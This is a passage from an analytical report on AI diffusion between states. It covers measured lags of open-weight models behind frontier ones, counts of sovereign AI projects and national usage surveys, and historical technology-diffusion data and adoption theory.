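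Four press remarks are a small sample, and people may remember them because R1 made them look foolish. But they show that followers can overestimate a lag too. Tsai's own company released the model that passed GPT-4 Turbo five months after he spoke, so contempt for foreign engineers can't explain his error. He may have been thinking of the American ban on selling China the best chips, an obstacle he knew well, much as Groves knew about the uranium.

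After R1, some people made the opposite error of thinking that the gap was about to close. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in the widely used Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that open-weight models would draw level on 3 December 2026. He doubted this himself, because the average gap over 18 tests had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, 93 days behind. If the two measures are comparable, the trend line underestimated the gap by three months and the flat average overestimated it by nearly two.

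In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up. She asked them how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

### The lags measured in 2026

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they resampled the test results many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. If they had required its estimated score to be strictly higher than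 the older leader's, the lag would have been six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Edwards and Emberson also measured the gap in points. It averaged eight, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The time lag and the score gap can change independently. For example, if the leaders start improving twice as fast and the follower stays four months behind, the gap in points doubles.

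The American government found a longer lag. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, reported on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI scored models with a method from school testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converted ability into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, got 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds on a given task about 12 times as high.

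*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covered only cyber skills. It estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had only a few of them.

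AISI warns that these results can't be used to infer lags in other capabilities, or to predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made unusually large advances in cyber skills. Later results suggest this caution was justified. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

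| Source | Model or models | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests private | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model on each day | Many tests, mostly public | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
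| Barry, after August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 3 |

The measured lags range from three to eight months, but they come from different tests and rules, so changes in them over time don't establish a trend. For example, in the same summer, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on one index and up to seven months behind on a cyber test. A forecaster who needs one number could reasonably use about six months and treat anything from three to nine as unsurprising.

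Those figures are for the fastest followers, and other countries have longer lags. In May 2025 the French firm Mistral released Medium 3, which scores almost as high on Epoch AI's index as o1-preview, released nearly eight months earlier. Falcon-40B, which a research institute in the United Arab Emirates released in 2023, scores 22 points below the March 2023 version of GPT-4. A short lag between America and China is therefore weak evidence about when a tenth state will be able to train a comparable model.

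### What helps followers catch up

Knowing that something is possible saves a follower from spending years on approaches that might not work. OpenAI kept the details of o1-preview secret, but its release showed that training a model to reason at length was effective. The Soviets had a similar advantage after Hiroshima, but an AI laboratory can also try a rival's model on the day it comes out.

Publication also helps others catch up. DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 and let anyone download the model, so later followers did not have to repeat all of its experiments. Cottier's account of GPT-3 likewise treats published research and free software as important.

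Training a model to a given level of performance also takes less computation over time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scores seven points higher and took 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. These estimates leave out the experiments that preceded training. Even so, a forecaster who assumed that every follower would need as much computation as OpenAI used would have made the same error as Groves and Carpenter.

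A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek did this openly when it used R1's answers to improve smaller models from Meta and Alibaba. Distilling a closed model without permission is more contentious. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models this way. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

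If distillation does matter a great deal, followers depend on the leader, because they need its model to learn from. The leader can also make distillation harder. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Anthropic had strengthened its defences and that American officials had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia. It suggested that the gap could widen to nine months. Raschka published his figure of 93 days six days later, but the models he measured had been trained before the new limits could have had much effect, so his figure does not refute that suggestion.

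Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, though there is less evidence that this has mattered between America and China. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 of them were still there in 2025. The founder of Moonshot AI did return from the United States, and a few such people may matter more than the average researcher. But a large movement of staff seems unlikely, because Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries and have fewer chips for experiments.

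### Why the lags look shorter than they are

Developers know which tests people will use to judge their models, and can train for them. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much this could matter. The model seemed about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which was fixed in advance. On a well-known set of public science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap was wider on two private tests, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on software and 46% to 63% on abstract puzzles.

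This doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, because the private tests may have covered skills in which its model was weaker. But Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and gives this as a reason its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short.

Developers can also choose which results to announce. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published for it, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Z.ai said in August that GLM-5.3 had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), but Barry's broader cyber index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial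 Analysis has since rebuilt its index so that laboratories cannot train on most of it.

Measured lags can also be wrong because developers keep some models private. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish it for another year, so anyone relying on announcements would have thought DeepMind took 19 months to beat GPT-3 instead of seven. If the leader holds back its best model, however, the lag looks shorter than it is. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, accepts a lag of four to seven months for that model only if one counts from public release dates and ignores Anthropic's Mythos models.

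Some errors instead make the lag look longer than it is. AISI did not tune its set-up for each open-weight model, and says it probably underestimated these models slightly. Testers who want to keep their questions secret may run a Chinese model through an outside host, whose copy may work less well than the developer's. These effects are probably smaller than the difference between results on public and private tests.

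### Downloading a model is not using it

A government that relies on open-weight models has to wait for developers to release the weights as well as to build the capability. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report by @IT on work by the research firm RedMonk, says that the gap between announcing a model and releasing its weights has been growing. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1 and never released those of a later model, Behemoth.

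The government then needs computers to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of five of Nvidia's newest Rubin chips, and answering queries requires additional memory. The government could use a smaller model, but smaller models lag further behind the leading ones.

Even firms, which can usually buy software faster than ministries can, may leave a capable model unused. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that open-weight models became good enough for much coding only in the summer of 2026. "Nobody" must be an exaggeration, but R1, which came closest to the frontier in January 2025, may well have had little practical effect for more than a year. The measured lags give the earliest date on which a state could have had a certain level of AI on its own computers,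 but finding out whether its officials use it requires asking the state.

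## Surveys of states: who builds, adapts and uses general-purpose AI

To find out how many states have advanced AI, researchers have counted the countries that train models, those that adapt foreign ones, those that pay for national projects and those whose residents use chatbots. The newest counts range from two countries to more than 150.

Some of these counts concern sovereign AI, meaning models or computing facilities that a state controls or pays for to depend less on foreign suppliers. The think tank CNAS keeps an index of government-backed sovereign AI projects. Its latest figures appear in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, updated in August 2026, and in a commentary, *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, looked for national language models in more than 80 countries and found active ones in about 55, according to Multiplayer.it's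 *Il paradosso della sovranità digitale*. Both counts exclude the United States and China.

Microsoft and Anthropic estimate AI use in each country from records of their own products. CoinGeek's *Global AI adoption climbs 1.5% in Q1 2026* reports Microsoft's estimates, and *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analyses conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

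| What a country needs to be counted | Countries | Date of data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that develop top-ranked models | 2, with rare exceptions | July 2026 | CNAS |
| A government-backed model trained from scratch | 25 at most, besides the US and China | June 2026 | CNAS |
| An active national language model, trained or adapted | About 55, besides the US and China | First half of 2026 | Multiplayer.it |
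| A government-backed AI project, even if only announced | 67, besides the US and China | June 2026 | CNAS |
| Over 30% of working-age people using generative AI | 26 | Early 2026 | CoinGeek |
| Some residents who use Claude | More than 150 | August 2025 | Appel and colleagues |

### Who trains models

The first edition of the CNAS index, published in April 2026, made an even stronger claim about the gap between the two leaders and everyone else. According to ZDNet Korea, it said that the United States and China owned 100% of the world's foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt. Taken literally, this was false. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's authors, says that the same edition included 17 projects to build models from scratch in other countries, and four more that combined this with adapting an existing model.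 The August edition says only that American and Chinese companies developed "virtually all" of the top-ranked models, and cites a public leaderboard.

Counterpoint's count of more than 170 models is compatible with the newer wording. Financiarul reports that developers adapted 56% of those models from foreign ones, which leaves about 75 others. Those 75 need not rank near the top of a leaderboard. According to CNAS, every from-scratch model in its index lags far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3.

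South Korea's A.X K1, which a group led by SK Telecom announced in December 2025, is one of the larger ones. CNAS records that it has 519 billion parameters, of which it uses 33 billion at a time, and that the group trained it for about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. The training text came to about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which gives

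6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about 60% of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3, released a year earlier. So a third country can train a model on nearly the scale DeepSeek managed in late 2024, though similar computation doesn't guarantee similar performance.

It is harder to say how many countries have trained a model of their own. CNAS lists 21 from-scratch projects on its index page, but its commentary puts them at about 40% of model projects, which would be 25 of roughly 63. The higher number may include projects that also adapted an existing model. The number of countries is probably lower than either figure, because a country can have several projects. The models Counterpoint counted are also concentrated. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* reports that South Korea has 17% of those built from scratch and Japan has 11%.

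CNAS and Counterpoint also disagree about which models count as national. CNAS requires material support from a government, whereas Counterpoint includes private developers. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes government funding in Brazil and Sweden, private funding for Mistral in France, and a mixture of the two in Thailand and Greece. Leaving out private models would understate what France has, since its government could turn to Mistral if it wanted a domestic supplier. But a private firm can refuse a contract or sell itself to foreigners, so treating its model as the state's would exaggerate the government's control.

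The existence of a model also doesn't prove that it works. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted models for different languages on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish them. They warn that a listing there shows only that somebody put effort into a language. They also estimated how many people speak a language covered by at least one ready-to-use conversational model, and found that the number rose sharply without the slow start of an S-curve. But one model can cover hundreds of languages on the day it comes out, so this number can jump before any of those speakers have tried the model. The number of users could still follow an ordinary S-curve.

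### Sixty-seven countries with a project

The number of governments in the CNAS index rose from 16 in 2023 to 67, plus the European Union, by June 2026. Together they had 184 projects. The ten newcomers in the first half of 2026 were all lower- or middle-income economies, including Nepal, Ghana, Paraguay and Papua New Guinea.

This rise is easier to interpret than the rise in Feldstein's count of AI surveillance, because CNAS records when each project was announced. The previous edition had 139 projects, with data to January 2026, and governments launched 41 more in the next six months. Together these account for 180 of the 184 projects, so the discovery of older projects probably explains very little of the recent growth.

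The early part of the series is less reliable. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts projects that were announced or became active on or after 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release. It includes older facilities only if they have since received new AI investment. The series therefore had to start near zero, even though some governments were already paying for supercomputers and language research. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to it would mistake CNAS's starting date for the beginning of the technology's spread.

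The rules also count very different projects equally. An infrastructure project with a published budget needs $2 million of public money to qualify, and a model or data project needs $250,000. The University of Cape Town is developing a computing centre with a grant of about $4.2 million and expects about 100 users in its first year. Abu Dhabi's government has a $3.54 billion computing service that is already running. Each counts as one project, although Abu Dhabi's costs over 800 times as much.

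CNAS labels each project as announced, in procurement, in development or operational, but its total of 67 countries combines all four. A project can qualify as announced before the government has invited any bids, provided it has some form of public contribution and a document such as a law or a signed agreement. Forty percent of the countries have only one project and would drop out of the count if it were cancelled. Computing infrastructure, rather than models, makes up 59% of the index and accounted for 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026.

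Spending is much more concentrated among states than projects are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90%. These totals combine money already spent, signed contracts and plans, so they may be a better guide to which governments announce large budgets than to where the computers are.

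### What these projects depend on

In April, about 70% of the projects in the CNAS index had a foreign partner, and Nvidia supplied chips to 52% of the infrastructure projects. By August these shares had fallen to 63% and 45%. About half of the projects added since January have no disclosed foreign partner. These figures do not necessarily show that states were becoming less dependent.

Missing information is a more likely explanation. CNAS counts a chip supplier as a partner, but newer projects have often not named one. The Cape Town centre, for example, has not disclosed which chips it will use. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. If that is right, most of the infrastructure projects without a disclosed foreign partner must have an undisclosed one or will need one later. Counterpoint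 examined models that were already active and found that 92% of them used Nvidia's chips.

Models create another dependency. Of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index that name a base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. The April edition also listed 14 Llama projects, so Llama seems to have gained none since. Consensus Drift notes that Meta has described its newer Muse Spark model as unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are another common base, has signalled a more closed approach. A state that relies on Llama therefore can't count on getting its successor. Some governments have responded by training their own models, and others by using Chinese ones, which now appear in the projects of six countries.

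Buying from a local company doesn't necessarily give a state more control. Cyprus Mail's *Sovereign AI boom raises questions over provider accountability* (2026) reports that the market-research firm Omdia examined 35 providers of "sovereign" AI in 20 countries and found that 28% published no evidence that their services were sovereign. American providers were generally more open about their services and offered better contract terms than most local ones, although Indian firms were an exception. A researcher who counted every state with a "sovereign" AI contract would therefore overestimate how many states control the AI they use.

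The large American companies sell such services too. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026) examines what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI offer governments and concludes that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. For example, Abu Dhabi's government owns its computing service and the data stay in the emirate, but Oracle runs the cloud and Nvidia made its more than 4,000 chips. Oracle could presumably stop running the cloud fairly quickly. If Nvidia stopped selling to Abu Dhabi, the installed chips would keep working, and the government would run short only when it wanted to add or replace chips.

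The number of companies or factories in a country is also a poor measure of what its government controls. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centres. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine of them, but only one is produced on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four are produced in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a company's headquarters nor a production site establishes government control. A Swiss firm may do its work abroad, and a foreign company may own a plant in Vietnam and decide where its output goes.

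National strategies don't fill this gap. Liu and Turobov's project reviewed 117 policy documents and found that a third of the 137 elements appeared in none of them. Policies tend to mention finished products such as language models and leave out the materials, chip packaging and networking hardware that make them usable. A forecaster who used these strategies to judge what a state still lacked would probably underestimate how long its project would take.

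The World Bank advises poorer countries not to try to build frontier models. According to Financial Express, its *World Development Report 2026* warns that the concentration of models, chips and computing leaves developing countries "potentially dependent on technologies they do not control", but recommends that they adapt existing models and buy from several suppliers so that they can switch. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) also concludes, from the experience of India and the UAE, that complete independence is unrealistic for most nations. If governments follow this advice, the number of countries that use AI could rise steeply while the number that train large models hardly changes.

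### What companies' records show about residents

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. For the second quarter of 2026, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports 18.8% worldwide and 33.0% in the United States, which ranked 21st. The Thai news site RYT9, covering the same estimates in September 2026, reports 73.3% for the UAE, 64.3% for Singapore and 13.4% for Thailand. 凤凰网 reports 70.1% for the UAE, probably by mistake, since that was Microsoft's figure for the previous quarter.

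In China, 16.4% used AI in the first quarter, slightly below the world average at the time, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. Neither China nor the United States, which together develop nearly all the leading models, is among the top 20 countries by share of users. Singapore and the UAE got far ahead of both without training a top-ranked model, because their residents could use foreign ones.

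Microsoft bases its estimates mainly on records from Windows computers and its own products, such as Bing and Copilot. It has only partial data on Apple devices and lacks consolidated data for Russia, Iran and China, so the Chinese figure is the least trustworthy. CoinGeek reports that Microsoft adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. These adjustments account for how many people own Apple devices, but not for any difference in how much Apple and Windows owners use AI.

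AI use has grown at almost the same percentage rate in richer and poorer countries, although press reports on these estimates emphasise the widening gap between them. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* put the gap at 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025, when the shares were 22.9% and 13.1%. By the second quarter of 2026 the gap was 12.6 points, with shares of 28.8% and 16.2%. The richer countries' share was about 1.75 times the poorer countries' share at the start and 1.78 times at the end. We would expect similar growth rates if the poorer countries were at an earlier point on a similar S-curve. In mid-2026 they had still not reached the richer countries' early-2025 share of 22.9%, so at that level they lagged by more than a year.

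Anthropic measures the amount of use instead of the number of users. Appel and colleagues divide a country's share of conversations with Claude by its share of the world's working-age people, so a country with 1% of the people and 3% of the conversations scores 3. In a sample of a million conversations from August 2025, Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore is second in both companies' rankings, but the UAE, which is first in Microsoft's, is not in Anthropic's top five.

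The two rankings could differ because people in the UAE prefer other chatbots, because many of them use AI only occasionally, or because use grew in the year between the two sets of data. Anthropic's figures cover only its own chatbot. They leave out businesses that connect their own software to Claude, because Anthropic has not published their locations. A country where everyone used DeepSeek instead would score close to zero. This matters most for poorer and sanctioned countries, since DeepSeek's free chatbot has gained ground in Africa and in states under sanctions, according to The Decoder.

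### Governments and armed forces

A government may make little use of AI even if most of its citizens use it every day, and an army may rely on a model that no civilian has seen. The CNAS index only partly measures government use, because its rules exclude contracts that mainly buy access to an ordinary commercial product. A ministry could give all its staff a foreign chatbot and not appear in the index. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) suggests that this omission is important, since governments may rely on commercial models for routine tasks and seek more control only for critical ones. The index therefore mainly covers work for which governments want their own system.

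The surveys do include some examples of use. An AI-assisted article in Middle East AI News reports that the UAE has built its government-owned Falcon H1 model into TAMM, an app for public services. Citizens can therefore use the model, though the article doesn't say how many do. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS says Apertus does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. Apertus is far behind the frontier, but it may be good enough for a canton that can't send such documents abroad.

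Other cases are at an earlier stage or are harder to classify. Consensus Drift lists a Vietnamese model for administrative work as a pilot. Oman has a model for internal government use, which could mean use by anything from a few offices to the whole civil service. Only the UAE's app is clearly in service, and we would need usage figures to say that its use is routine.

The evidence on military use is even thinner. CNAS mentions a French defence AI programme that began in 2025 and a Ukrainian defence data platform from 2026. These show that governments have decided to invest, but not that soldiers regularly use a general-purpose model. Armed forces have good reasons to hide such use, and the index leaves out the United States and China, whose forces have the easiest access to leading models. A count of military users from these sources would be close to zero and almost certainly too low.

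### Whether anyone underestimated the spread

The CNAS count rose from 16 governments to 67 in about three years, but we can't tell from this whether forecasters underestimated the spread, because the figures include no earlier forecast to compare with the count. To measure an error, we would need forecasts from about 2018 to 2023 of how many states would have a national model or a government-backed project by a given date.

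More recent forecasts can be tested only if they are worded clearly enough. IT-Online's *AI platforms lean towards region-specific infrastructure* (January 2026) reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 35% of countries would be "locked into" region-specific AI platforms by 2027, up from 5%. That is 68 of the world's roughly 195 countries, almost exactly the number with a project in the CNAS index in June 2026. Gartner could claim to have been right a year early if having a project counted as being locked in, but one announced data centre doesn't lock a country into anything. If the test is whether a government would find it hard to leave its regional platform, the number could be very small.

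Consensus Drift contains a more testable projection. The post estimates that if Alibaba's Qwen keeps gaining one government-backed project every three months, and the overall pace of new projects doesn't increase much, Chinese open-weight models could be the base for about a quarter of new sovereign models by the end of 2027. CNAS plans to keep updating the index, which could show whether the projection was right.

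## Cross-country data and theory: why some technologies reach many states quickly

Counts of states that use AI go back only a few years, but economists have much longer records for older technologies. These records help explain why the telephone took most of a century to reach some countries while the internet usually took less than ten years.

### Two centuries of adoption dates

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In their 2008 draft, the average was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in that draft, and differences between countries explained 18%. Knowing the technology is therefore more useful than knowing the country for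 predicting when a country will adopt it.

Newer technologies spread faster, and this acceleration began long before digital technology or post-war globalisation.

The economists did not look up the date of each country's first telephone. They inferred it from how use grew afterwards. A simplified version of the equation is

ln(use in year t) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D),

where τ is the year of invention and D is the country's adoption lag. The last term climbs steeply just after the year τ + D and then flattens, so a country whose growth is slowing quickly must have started recently. A larger D moves the curve to the right. A smaller a lowers it, meaning that the country uses the technology less intensively at every stage. These lags run from the year of invention, so even the inventor's own country can have one.

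Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The table gives some of their results, with intensity of use converted to a percentage of the average in 17 rich countries, including Japan, that they call Western.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Lags of the middle 80% of countries | Average intensity of use |
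|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 21 to 180 | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 4 to 92 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 16 to 71 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 6 to 65 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 | 55% |
| Mobile telephones | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 19 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 to 9 | 47% |

For forecasting how many states will have a technology by a given date, the range of adoption lags matters more than the average. The middle 80% of countries adopted the telephone over a span of 88 years and the internet over a span of six. If the middle 80% of 139 countries adopted each technology at an even pace, a forecast that was two years too late would have missed two or three countries for the telephone and about 37 for the internet. Forecasters of recent technologies can therefore predict timing much more accurately than their predecessors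 and still make larger errors in the number of countries.

These data don't help estimate a ceiling on how many states adopt a technology. Comin and Mestieri chose technologies with good coverage of both rich and poor countries, so a weapon that only nine states acquired could not have qualified. They then assumed that their 25 technologies were representative of everything invented in the period. They also had to discard about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, mostly because the records began too late to show the early, curved part of the growth.

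Recent inventions don't always spread quickly either. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), added mobile networks and green technologies to the data. The average lag was two years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks, 37 years for electric cars and 56 years for solar power. Part of the difference comes from the starting dates. The paper dates solar power from a cell made in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, long before either was cheap enough to sell widely. AI has the same problem. Counting from the neural networks of the late 1950s instead of ChatGPT's release in 2022 would add more than sixty years to every country's lag.

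### Arrival and intensity

Poorer countries now get new technologies almost as soon as richer ones, but they still use them much less. Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 to reach any other. For one invented in 1980, the figures are about 11 and 14 years, so the gap shrank from over 40 years to about four. But by the same kind of calculation, non-Western countries' intensity of use fell from 55% of the Western level to 25%. These percentages already adjust for richer countries' tendency to buy more of everything, so the unadjusted gap per person is wider.

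The fall in intensity may not have been steady. In the table, the average country is further behind in cars and telephones than in personal computers. Comin and Mestieri considered whether the gap had opened all at once around 1860, but preferred a steady decline in intensity because it fitted the data better. If the gap opened once and then stayed the same, there is less reason to expect it to be wider for AI than it was for the telephone.

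Fink and colleagues report that intensity has begun to converge for technologies invented since 1990. Their evidence is three generations of mobile network, for which they put developing countries at 110%, 98% and 135% of the level in advanced economies. But these figures measure how many people live within reach of a signal, and people can live within reach of one without owning a telephone. For mobile telephones and the internet, they put the average country at about 43% of the advanced level in the same paper. The apparent convergence is therefore mostly further evidence that technologies now arrive quickly.

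A count of states that have at least one ministry using a language model measures arrival. It could rise from a few states to nearly all of them within several years, as it did for the internet. A count of states where half of all officials use one every day measures intensity, and it could stay low for decades after the first count has stopped rising. The order in which states reach either measure's threshold may be easier to predict than the pace. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' rankings by level of adoption are very similar from one technology to the next.

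### Cost and organisational change

Explaining why some technologies have much longer lags than others requires theory. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) lists four influences: the technology's traits, the flow of information, a country's capacity to absorb the technology, and its policies and intellectual property rules. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which he developed for military innovations and restates in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), is narrower and makes clearer predictions. In his theory, an innovation spreads more slowly the more each unit costs and the more an organisation has to change to use it. Change is hardest when it alters what the organisation sees as its main task or threatens the people with the highest status, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

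Aircraft carriers score high on both scales. Only rich states can afford them, and launching and recovering aircraft at sea while coordinating with other ships is very difficult. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Britain could afford carriers and had invented them in 1918, but its navy was built around battleships and used the aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a floating airfield.

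The table applies the two scales to five technologies. Horowitz's article gives no numerical thresholds, so the ratings are rough judgements.

| Technology | Cost per unit | Organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Very high: nobody sold one, so each state had to build plants for uranium or plutonium | Low to medium: existing types of bomber could carry the first bombs, and a small force could look after them |
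| Armed drones | Medium: a few cost far less than a fighter squadron, and several countries sell them | Medium: they need crews, a base and a way of choosing targets, but the seller can provide training |
| Packaged surveillance | Low to medium: a government can start with one city, often on credit | Low: police already watch cameras, and the supplier helps to run the system |
| Training a frontier model | Very high: it takes a huge number of advanced chips for months, plus many failed experiments | Medium: it takes a new team of scarce specialists, but existing ministries can carry on as before |
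| Running an open-weight model | Low: the model is usually free, so the state pays mainly for computers and staff | Low for translation or drafting, high for decisions about benefits, arrests or targets |

These ratings match the order of the counts. Nine states have nuclear weapons and companies in two countries train nearly all the top-ranked AI models, while more than fifty states have armed drones and nearly a hundred have AI surveillance. The match only weakly supports the theory, because anyone rating these technologies today knows how far they have spread. A fair test would need ratings made before the technologies spread.

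Even good ratings leave out two things that earlier forecasters misjudged: whether a state wants the technology, as with nuclear weapons, and whether a new seller will make it cheaper, as Turkey did with armed drones.

The split rating for open-weight models matters most for AI. A ministry can begin by using a model for translation, which hardly changes anyone's job. Before it lets the same model decide benefit claims, it must settle who checks the decisions, who answers for mistakes and how a citizen can appeal, so this second use should spread far more slowly.

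### What commercial origin changes

Horowitz argues that technologies with commercial uses spread faster than purely military ones. Nineteenth-century armies used railways to move troops, but merchants also wanted them for freight, and dense networks soon covered so much of the world that no country could keep a military advantage in them. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market and have been unusually hard to copy. Horowitz compares AI, which has uses from shopping to farming, to electricity or the combustion engine, and so expects much of it to spread as railways did.

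He adds two qualifications. Some military systems, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, may have no civilian counterpart, and others need extra protection against hacking and deception. He expected both kinds to spread slowly. AI is also expensive to create, though running it costs much less. If companies in most countries still couldn't afford the computing, he thought, the technology would spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage.

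Horowitz was writing about systems built for one task, before general-purpose language models existed. He suggested that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or at least fast followers. None of the four countries has a company that regularly trains top-ranked models, so commercial demand has not been enough to spread training, the most expensive step. It has spread access to models, partly because companies now give away models that are very expensive to train. Horowitz did not include this channel in his list for the high-cost case. His article mentions open-source development only as something that would speed the spread of commercial AI.

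Commercial origin does not remove organisational resistance. Horowitz contrasts two American military projects. Project Maven, which used AI to label objects in drone video, was fairly easy to introduce because it threatened nobody's position. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, lost out to a refuelling drone that supports piloted aircraft. A rich state with the necessary technology backed both projects, yet a single forecast for "military AI" would be wrong about at least one of them.

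### The case for slow spread

People who expect AI to spread slowly argue that the gains from a general-purpose technology come from reorganising work around it, and that organisations do this slowly however good the technology is.

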